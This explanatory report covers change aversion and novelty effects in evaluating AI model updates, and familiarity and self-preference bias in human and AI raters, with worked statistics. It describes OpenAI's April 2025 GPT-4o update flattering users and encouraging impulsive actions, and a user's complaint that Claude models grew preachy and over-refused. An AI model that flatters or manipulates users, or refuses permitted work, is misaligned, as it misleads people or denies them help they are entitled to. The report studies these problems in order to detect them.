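Change aversion is a temporary dip in satisfaction after a product changes. Sedley's *Change aversion*, a guide based on work at Google, attributes it partly to expert users suddenly becoming novices. People who run online experiments describe a similar pattern, the primacy effect, in which a new version does badly at first and improves as users get used to it. For example, when a website rearranges its menus, experienced visitors are slower until they learn the new layout. The two terms overlap, but slowness and dissatisfaction can each occur without the other. Relearning also takes time, which can be a good reason to prefer the old version, so a primacy effect is not necessarily status quo bias.

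The novelty effect is the opposite: a new version does well at first and then loses some or all of its advantage. Microsoft tried replacing the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one for its Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28 percent, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people were clicking because they expected the old button and were confused. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them. An early gain may therefore not mean that people liked the change.

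Suppose a new model will eventually raise users' satisfaction by 2 points. At first, change aversion lowers it by 6 points, but this penalty halves every week. The effect measured in week n is

effect = 2 − 6 × (1/2)^(n − 1)

| Week | Effect that week | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | +1.25 | −0.81 |
| 5 | +1.63 | −0.33 |
| 6 | +1.81 | +0.03 |

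A company that stops after two weeks sees an average loss of 2.5 points and rejects the better model. Even a four-week test shows a loss if the company averages all four weeks, although users have been happier with the new model since week three. Kohavi and colleagues suggest leaving out the first week. The four-week test would then show a gain of 0.25 points, but the two-week test would still show a loss.

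With the signs reversed, the same arithmetic describes a worse model with novelty appeal. It scores +4 and +1 in the first two weeks, then −0.5 and −1.25 in the next two. The change was milder in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the warm versions' lead on engagingness shrank but did not disappear.

### Separating passing effects from lasting ones

One way to detect these effects is to follow both groups over time. Sadeghi and colleagues calculate how much users' response changes with experience:

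effect of experience = (new model now − new model at first) − (old model now − old model at first)

Suppose satisfaction rises from 66 to 74.25 over four weeks among people with the new model, and from 70 to 73 among people with the old one. The first group gained 8.25 points, but the second group also gained 3, so 3 of the first group's points probably have another cause. The remaining 5.25 points match the recovery from −4 to +1.25 in the table.

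With this method, outside events can look like adjustment if they affect the groups differently. If the new model is especially good at homework and the school term starts in week three, its lead will grow even if nobody has become more used to it.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a more reliable but more demanding method used at Google. On any given day, the researchers compared people who had long been seeing a change with people who were seeing it only that day. Both groups saw the same version, so any difference came from their earlier experience. Over studies that usually lasted about three months, people's willingness to click on search adverts gradually settled at a new level. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have favoured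 showing more.

Another option is to look only at new users, who have no habits from the old version. In the worked example, they would show the full 2-point gain from the first week. But someone new to ChatGPT may have used another assistant for years. New users may also want different things from existing users. The reaction of someone who signs up to plan a holiday is weak evidence of how a new model will suit a programmer who has used the old one every day. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect different needs rather than aversion.

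Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that running a test for longer brings its own problems, including survivorship bias. Suppose 80 percent of users rate a new model 7 out of 10 and the rest rate it 2, for an average of 6. If the unhappy users all leave, the average rises to 7 without anyone changing their mind. A company could easily mistake this rise for recovery from change aversion.

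*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a way to predict lasting effects from short experiments and checks the predictions against later outcomes. This could save time, but it needs early signs of those effects. If a catchphrase starts to irritate people only after three months, there may be no sign of it in the first two weeks.

### How often do early results reverse?

Reversals like the one in the worked example seem to be rare. Kohavi and colleagues found no Microsoft experiment in which these effects turned a statistically significant loss into a significant gain, or the reverse. Significant losses more often grew over time, so the researchers saw little value in extending a test that was still significantly negative after a couple of weeks.

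They also found that most suspected cases of primacy or novelty were noise. In a 21-day test with a steady supply of new users, the margin of error on the first day is √21, or about 4.6, times as wide as at the end. Even if the change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the final margin. The running average then drifts back towards zero as more data arrives. After a bad first day, a team that wants its idea to succeed can easily mistake this drift for users getting used to the change.

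*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an automatic check that found novelty effects in many experiments. The experimenters had not expected most of these effects. Big changes were among the most likely to produce them. A new model that changes the tone of every answer is a bigger change than a relabelled button, so reversals may be more common for AI models than for Microsoft's websites. We found no published week-by-week results from a company's test of a chat model that could settle this.

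Checking for reversals can be worthwhile even if they are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 products that fail a two-week test are better than what they would replace. Extending all 100 tests to find those five makes little sense for button designs, which are quick to produce, but it may make sense for AI models that each took months to develop.

### The update that users seemed to like

Short tests can also favour a model that the company soon regrets releasing. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers sensed a problem but did not explicitly identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

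OpenAI chose to act on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later described the decision to release the update as "the wrong call".

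OpenAI said in its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests a novelty effect, in which users enjoy praise at first and then tire of it. But OpenAI did not publish how users' ratings changed during the test, so we can't tell whether users tired of the praise.

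OpenAI's later account points to a different problem: the test did not measure the right things. If users keep enjoying flattery, a longer test of what they enjoy will keep favouring it. OpenAI also worried that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A small test may include few conversations in which such responses do serious harm, and the users in them may still give the answer a thumbs-up.

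It would have been a mistake to attribute the testers' unease to habit, even though their reaction is just what we would expect from change aversion. They were experienced, and they noticed an unfamiliar tone and felt uneasy without being able to say exactly why.

OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems with personality or reliability, even when user tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. This policy should catch more updates like the one in April. It also gives more influence to people who know the current model well, so it may delay a good model that feels strange to them.

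### What companies do for existing users

Advice on managing change aversion predates chat assistants. When Google replaced its list of online documents with Google Drive in 2012, it followed a ten-step plan that included warning users, explaining the benefits, letting them switch between the old and new designs, and telling them what it had improved in response to their comments. *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch* (Sedley and Müller, 2013) reports that users reacted much better than they had to launches without such a plan. But those launches involved different products, and Sedley and Müller acknowledge that controlled experiments would be needed to find out what each step contributes.

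AI companies now take several of these steps. The most common is advance notice, though the amount varies widely:

| Model | Announcement | Retirement | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| OpenAI o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 16 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 28 days |
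| Claude Sonnet 4.5 for developers | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |

The dates for GPT-5.5 come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), and those for Claude from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic also lists the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, which is 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Firms can use this date to judge whether they will have a model long enough to justify the effort of learning it. A month's notice of retirement gives people time to switch models but comes too late for that decision. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5 in April, so its users had less than six months with it.

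Business customers often keep access to old models for longer. They could use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI removed it from ordinary chats, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Administrators of company and university accounts can also switch on certain older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These policies mainly help with switching costs, which are probably largest for organisations with established workflows. They do much less for individuals attached to a model. OpenAI lets users continue their old GPT-4o conversations, but a newer model now writes the replies.

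Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the loss to users who value particular models among the disadvantages of retiring them. The company has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model needs to run) of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists, but users can't talk to a model that is only stored. Anthropic usually shuts older models down completely because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number it offers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. It made an exception for Opus 3, partly because the model was popular, but has not promised to do the same for later models.

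Companies can also let users adjust the new model's persona, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's settings for warmth and emoji. This may be enough for someone whose only complaint is that the new model is too cold, and it doesn't require the company to keep the old one running. But it can't bring back the old model's reasoning habits or phrases if the settings don't cover them.

Complaints about persona have shaped releases too. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March 2026, directly reflected users' feedback about tone, relevance and conversational flow. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI adjusted the model to use fewer teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe…". In May it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer answers that were too long or full of bullet points. These changes addressed habits that annoyed people in models they already used, so familiarity had not made users like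 everything their assistant did.

### Keeping a worse model or dismissing a real complaint

When users object to a replacement model, a company can err by keeping a less safe model because people are used to it, or by dismissing a real decline in quality as resistance to change.

The best reason to replace an old model despite complaints is that users can't see some of the most important differences, such as GPT-4o's weaker crisis detection in Keeman and Keeman's test. Suppose the old model misses signs of danger in 2 percent of crisis conversations and its replacement misses them in 1 percent. With 10,000 such conversations a day, keeping the old model for another 30 days means 3,000 more misses. A missed crisis may also do lasting harm, while users usually get over their discomfort with a new tone.

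Offering the old model only to people who ask for it would reduce the number of misses, since few people would choose it. But many of those who do may rely on it for emotional support, so a larger share of their conversations could be dangerous. Removing the model also has risks, because some of these users may move to a product from a less careful company.

However, calling a complaint "change aversion" makes it easy to ignore. Sedley warns that change aversion "isn't an excuse" for making a product worse. Satisfaction should at least return to its old level if the new version is better, but will settle lower if it is worse. O'Reilly's *Sometimes It’s Not the Change They Hate* likewise advises companies to check whether they have made a mistake before blaming users. One of its first questions is whether they tested the design with users before launch.

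Spool (2012), in *Google's Take on "Change Aversion" Misses the Point*, argues that people aren't averse to change, and gives the example of a teenager delighted with a first mobile phone. Sedley and Müller reply, in effect, that a first phone doesn't take away anything familiar. This is a fair answer to the example, but it also implies that companies should ask what users have lost, not just wait for them to get used to the loss.

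Specific complaints are easier to assess. In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), Grush complained that recent Claude models had become preachy and too ready to refuse requests. One model refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. In an informal poll of 168 readers, 36 percent agreed that Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39 percent had noticed no problem. Neither the article nor the poll can show that the models got worse, especially since Claude accepted the alien story when Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation.

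Anthropic could check this complaint by running the same prompts many times on the old and new models. If the old model refused 2 times out of 50 and the new one 12 times, Grush's habits could not explain the difference. The company would still have to decide whether the extra refusals were justified. A complaint that Claude no longer feels like a collaborator would be much harder to test.

In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-6.2, so users were reacting when change aversion would be strongest. Their complaints could also be early reports of a real fault, as the reactions to the April 2025 update were.

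Companies can reduce the harm from either mistake by offering both models for several weeks. If the new one is worse, people can go back to the old one while the company fixes it. If the complaints are mostly change aversion, satisfaction should recover among people who keep using the new model, but the company can interpret that recovery only if it also counts those who switch back or leave. Offering both is a sensible default when the two models are about equally safe. When the company has good evidence that the old model is dangerous, it has much less reason to wait for users to adjust.

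## How can the bias be measured and corrected?

Researchers can't separate a familiarity bonus from quality using votes alone, so they need to know something about the judges or control what the judges see and use. They can do this in at least four ways, ranging from a question on a sign-up form to a trial that lasts weeks.

### Four experimental designs

The simplest design is to ask raters, before they start, which assistants they use and how often. Researchers can then check whether A's users choose A's answers more often than B's users do. Existing preference data rarely allow this check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that a typical dataset contains the prompts, answers and choices, but often no reliable rater IDs and usually no record of what raters had seen before. The paper addresses a different possible bias and proposes an audit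 to test whether stressful work shifts raters' judgements.

A difference between the two groups could still come from taste and not habit, because people chose their own assistants.

The second design shows the same pairs with and without the models' names. If A wins 52 percent of votes blind and 57 percent labelled, showing the names raises A's share by 5 points. Different people should judge each version, because someone who has already judged a pair blind may repeat their choice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used the same pairs with and without a label to study how people judge advertising in AI replies. Random halves of the ratings agreed closely (a reliability of about 0.97 with or without the label), so this design can give stable results with human raters.

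This design measures the effect of brand loyalty and trust, but not the effect of a familiar style, because judges can see that style in both versions. Some of the measured effect may be reasonable if judges have good reason to trust the model.

The third design swaps the names, so that each answer appears as A's for some judges and as B's for others. The text stays the same, so any change in the votes must come from the label. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between items from different sources, used four versions of each pair, with the true and swapped sources each shown in both orders. An experiment with people could do the same and give each person only one version. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of fallacies in written comments more than AI models' judgements of the same comments.

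A label may raise a model's ratings because the model is famous rather than because the judge uses it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the label's effect among users of model A, users of model B and people who use neither. Regular users may also notice that an answer labeled with their assistant's name doesn't sound like their assistant, and stop believing the labels.

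In the fourth design, which the trials of assigned assistants did not include, researchers randomly assign people to use A or B for two weeks, then have both groups judge the same blind pairs. Random assignment makes the groups' tastes similar at the start, so any difference at the end that is larger than chance would produce must come from using the assistants. To avoid survivorship bias, the researchers should also collect judgements from people who stopped using their assigned model.

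This experiment is the strongest test of whether use changes people's taste in answers. It doesn't measure the effect of model names or how reluctant people are to lose a model, but researchers could add a round with labelled answers and let participants keep or change assistants at the end. Two weeks may be too short to produce the habits of someone who has used an assistant for years. The result won't show whether the preference is a mistake or reflects a real benefit of practice, though timing how quickly each group finds a fact in each answer would help.

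### Estimating the effect

Suppose the two groups judge the same blind pairs, and A wins 58 percent of the votes from its own users and 46 percent from B's users. The 8 points above 50 percent among A's users may not all be bias, because unbiased users would also choose A more than half the time if it is slightly better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour answers from their own family of models, and shows that differences in answer quality can badly distort the measured bias. When each judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for other families, Qwen seemed to have a 16-point bias and Yi almost none, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the support each family's answers received from their own family's judge was compared with the support the same answers received from other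 judges, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

A familiarity model makes the same kind of comparison between groups of people:

log-odds of preferring A = (r_A − r_B) + δ × (f_A − f_B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses. The r terms are the models' Bradley–Terry scores, the f terms are the judge's prior use of each model, and δ is the strength of the familiarity effect. In the simplest version, f is 1 for the model a person was assigned and 0 for the other, which gives two equations:

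A's users: log(58/42) = 0.32 = (r_A − r_B) + δ

B's users: log(46/54) = −0.16 = (r_A − r_B) − δ

Adding the equations and halving the result gives a score difference of 0.08, so A would win about 52 percent of votes if familiarity had no effect. Subtracting them and halving gives a δ of about 0.24. In this example, familiarity matters about three times as much as the difference between the models. The choice of raters could therefore decide the winner, because A would lose the overall vote if fewer than a third of the raters were its users.

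The calculation assumes that familiarity helps both models equally. Testing this would require a third group of people who had used neither model. If they chose A 52 percent of the time, the assumption would look reasonable. If they chose A 55 percent of the time, having used A would add only 3 points to its share, while having used B would subtract 9.

### How many votes would it take?

Small effects need a lot of votes. To detect that A's true win rate is above or below 50 percent by a margin d, researchers need about

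votes = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. A similar formula applies when comparing two equal groups of users.

| Result to detect | Untied votes needed |
|---|---|
| A wins 55%, not 50% | About 780 |
| A wins 52%, not 50% | About 4,900 |
| A wins 51%, not 50% | About 19,600 |
| A wins 58% among its own users and 46% among B's | About 540 in total |
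| A wins 52% among its own users and 48% among B's | About 4,900 in total |

Surge AI's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 had roughly 774 untied votes, about enough to reliably detect a 55–45 preference but far too few for the 52.7 percent it found. Larger effects take far fewer votes to detect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a 65 percent win rate.

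These numbers are correct only if every vote is independent. If each person votes 20 times and the correlation between one person's votes is only 0.05, researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many votes. The requirement then rises from 4,900 votes to about 9,600, from 480 people. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking each person for more votes.

### Adjusting for who voted

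The simplest correction is to give each model's users equal total weight. Suppose A's users cast 700 of 1,000 votes and B's users cast the other 300. With the win rates above, A gets 54.4 percent of the raw vote and 52 percent of the weighted vote. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since the 1,000 votes are now only as informative as 840 votes split evenly between the two groups. With a 900–100 split, they would be only as informative as 360.

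Balancing can't work for a model that nobody has used yet. Researchers could instead recruit raters who have used neither the new model nor the incumbent it is compared with. But most of these raters probably use another assistant, whose style may be closer to one of the two models.

Adding a familiarity term to the rating formula makes much the same correction for many models at once. The term can use the number of hours a rater has spent with each model, instead of only whether the rater has used it. We know of no published results from such a term.

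If the term relies on which assistant voters say they use, δ will include the tastes that led them to choose it. It would be better to estimate δ in a randomised trial and apply that estimate to the arena's votes. The correction would still be approximate, because arena voters may have used their assistants for far longer than the people in the trial.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also try to teach a reward model to ignore a feature, such as jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model further on these counterfactual pairs, with the original winner still marked as better.

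On average, this reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The gap between reward models and people in how often they chose the answers with the exaggerated feature fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The largest improvements were for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

The correction increased disagreement between the reward models and people on two features, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list-like structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for excessive agreement. Before the correction, the models' preference for structure was about as strong as people's and their preference for excessive agreement was somewhat weaker, so there was no excess to remove.

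Developers could use the same method to correct for familiarity by rewriting answers in the incumbent's persona. But if they rewrote only losing answers, the reward model could learn to penalize that persona. Rewriting winning answers just as often would be safer, because the persona would no longer predict which answer wins. This version is untested, and it would remove any preference for the persona that people have for good reasons.

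Another approach is to give less weight to choices that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a Bradley–Terry formula with an extra number, β, for how reliable a choice is:

P(chosen answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_chosen − r_rejected)))

This β is different from the one that keeps a model close to its reference. A choice with a β near 1 counts almost fully, and one with a β near 0 hardly counts. Developers usually use the same β for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead had an AI model estimate the probability, D, that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

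β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. β therefore drops sharply, from 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.3 to 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases, with three biased choices in the training data for every unbiased one. The model trained with a varying β gave the least biased answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training. Models trained on the same data with a fixed β did so about 1.7 percent of the time. When the training data had equal numbers of biased and unbiased choices, the figures were 82.7 percent with the varying β and 47.9 percent with a fixed one.

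These figures are good evidence that the method works when a bias is easy to detect. It improved results by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the detector identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types where the detector's accuracy was below 55 percent.

This result is much weaker evidence that the method would work for familiar personas. The researchers created the biased choices themselves, and they could treat one answer to every question as correct. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector. Nobody could easily label such examples for a persona, because the right level of warmth depends on the person. The detector would also need to know which assistant the rater uses, which the two answers don't show.

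The dataset may well include status quo bias, because *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses status quo scenarios adapted from the same source. But those scenarios involve choosing whether to change an existing arrangement, which is quite different from choosing between two writing styles.

### Correcting the raters

Developers might also reduce the bias before it enters the data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people judge short clips of a vehicle moving around a map in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Training people to use a particular standard made their choices follow it closely. Rewording the question alone also helped, but only for some standards and settings. Training in one of the standards had no effect when people moved to a new task, perhaps because they were tired.

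Developers could ask raters of chat assistants which answer would be more useful to someone who has used neither assistant. This might make raters think about their habits, but they may not know how a newcomer would react. Asking raters to check their own choices may not help much either, because raters in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. Reward models trained on unreliable labels also showed no problem on the usual tests, so developers can't rely on those tests to tell whether a correction has worked. A better check is whether the corrected model predicts the choices of people who are new to both assistants.

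### How a correction can erase a real preference

Any correction that gives less weight to votes for the voter's own assistant can go too far. In the example with 700 votes from A's users and 300 from B's, A wins 406 votes from its own users and 138 from B's, while B wins 294 from A's users and 162 from its own. If a developer counts votes for the voter's own assistant at half weight, A has 203 + 138 = 341 votes and B has 294 + 81 = 375. A's share falls to 48 percent, although it would win 52 percent if familiarity had no effect.

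The familiarity model avoids this mistake, but it can still remove a real preference if people chose their own assistants. Suppose A writes better code and B writes better letters, and programmers mostly use A while everyone else mostly uses B. Each group judges its own kind of task and prefers its own assistant for a good reason. In the fitted model, the whole difference would count as familiarity and A and B would appear nearly equal, which would mislead both groups. Including the type of task in the formula would help here, but there may be other differences that nobody recorded.

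Even a δ from a randomised trial may reflect a real benefit rather than an error to remove. If people learn to use A's answers better over two weeks with it, a developer should count that benefit when choosing a model for existing users but not when choosing one for newcomers. It therefore makes sense to publish separate results for A's users, B's users and newcomers alongside any corrected figure.

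Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model can be paternalistic when it overrules what people say they prefer. They defend their method by limiting it to situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. There are no such experiments on familiar AI personas, so a developer who discounts preferences for them has a weaker defence.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

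AI models increasingly judge other models' answers in place of people. An AI judge doesn't use an assistant every day and loses nothing when a company retires one, so it should not have status quo bias in the usual sense. But it may favour text that resembles its own or that it can easily predict, and the evidence from 2026 conflicts on both.

Ansari and colleagues found that models strongly favored their own answers. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed the same answer. All eight models did this, by between 0.32 and 2.94 positions. The comparison holds answer quality fixed, but doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know which rankings were closer to expert opinion.

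Awuni and colleagues found a smaller effect of 3.4 to 8.4 points in all four families they tested, even though no judge rated its own answers. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no general preference for a model's own work in blind judgements. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections. Most gave their own selections higher average scores. This difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

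These results may be compatible. Chae and colleagues used a fixed list so that the models' writing styles couldn't affect the scores. If AI judges favour their own answers because of style, the preference should disappear in such a test. A preference based on style would be similar to a person's preference for a familiar persona.

The effect of labels is also disputed. Chae and colleagues told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. But when Ansari and colleagues showed the models' real names, the preference for own answers fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. One possible reason is that a model may not recognise its own product name, whereas the label "your own selection" is explicit.

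Hiding names is still worthwhile, even though it doesn't remove a preference for style, because names can also have effects unrelated to self-preference. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for a text rose from 11 to 51 percent when the text carried a false Claude label. In a pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an AI judge gave the same document a lower score when its filename named a chatbot as the author than when it named a person.

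*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) suggests that a familiar name may matter most when the options are otherwise similar. AI models asked to recommend products favoured real brands over invented ones when the products looked the same. When the invented brand had better specifications, the models chose the real one only 1.7 to 4.6 percent of the time. But many comparisons of AI answers are close, so even a preference that only breaks ties could affect a ranking.

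Researchers also disagree about predictable text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to favor answers they could predict more easily. When they accounted for this, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61 percent. As with typicality bias in people, this result doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training makes model judges favor predictable writing more. They asked two families of models, at each stage of training, which of two stories was better. By their best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. They used only ten writing prompts and fairly small models.

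The results may disagree partly because the studies tested different things. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training increases a judge's preference for predictable text, and they showed each judge only stories from the other model family. Awuni and colleagues tested whether fully trained judges favour text from their own family. A judge could favour its own family's style without favouring predictable text from other sources, just as a person could like their usual assistant's style without liking typical text in general.

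Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making the writing more random produced less predictable stories, but some contained contradictions. When they read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that chooses predictable text may therefore just be choosing the better story.

AI judges also add their own biases. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, reversing the order of two answers changed the winner 55 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose the excessively agreeable answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Using a single AI judge instead of human raters could therefore replace many people's varied habits with one model's consistent ones. Using judges from several model families and showing every pair in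 both orders would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't remove preferences that all the judges share.
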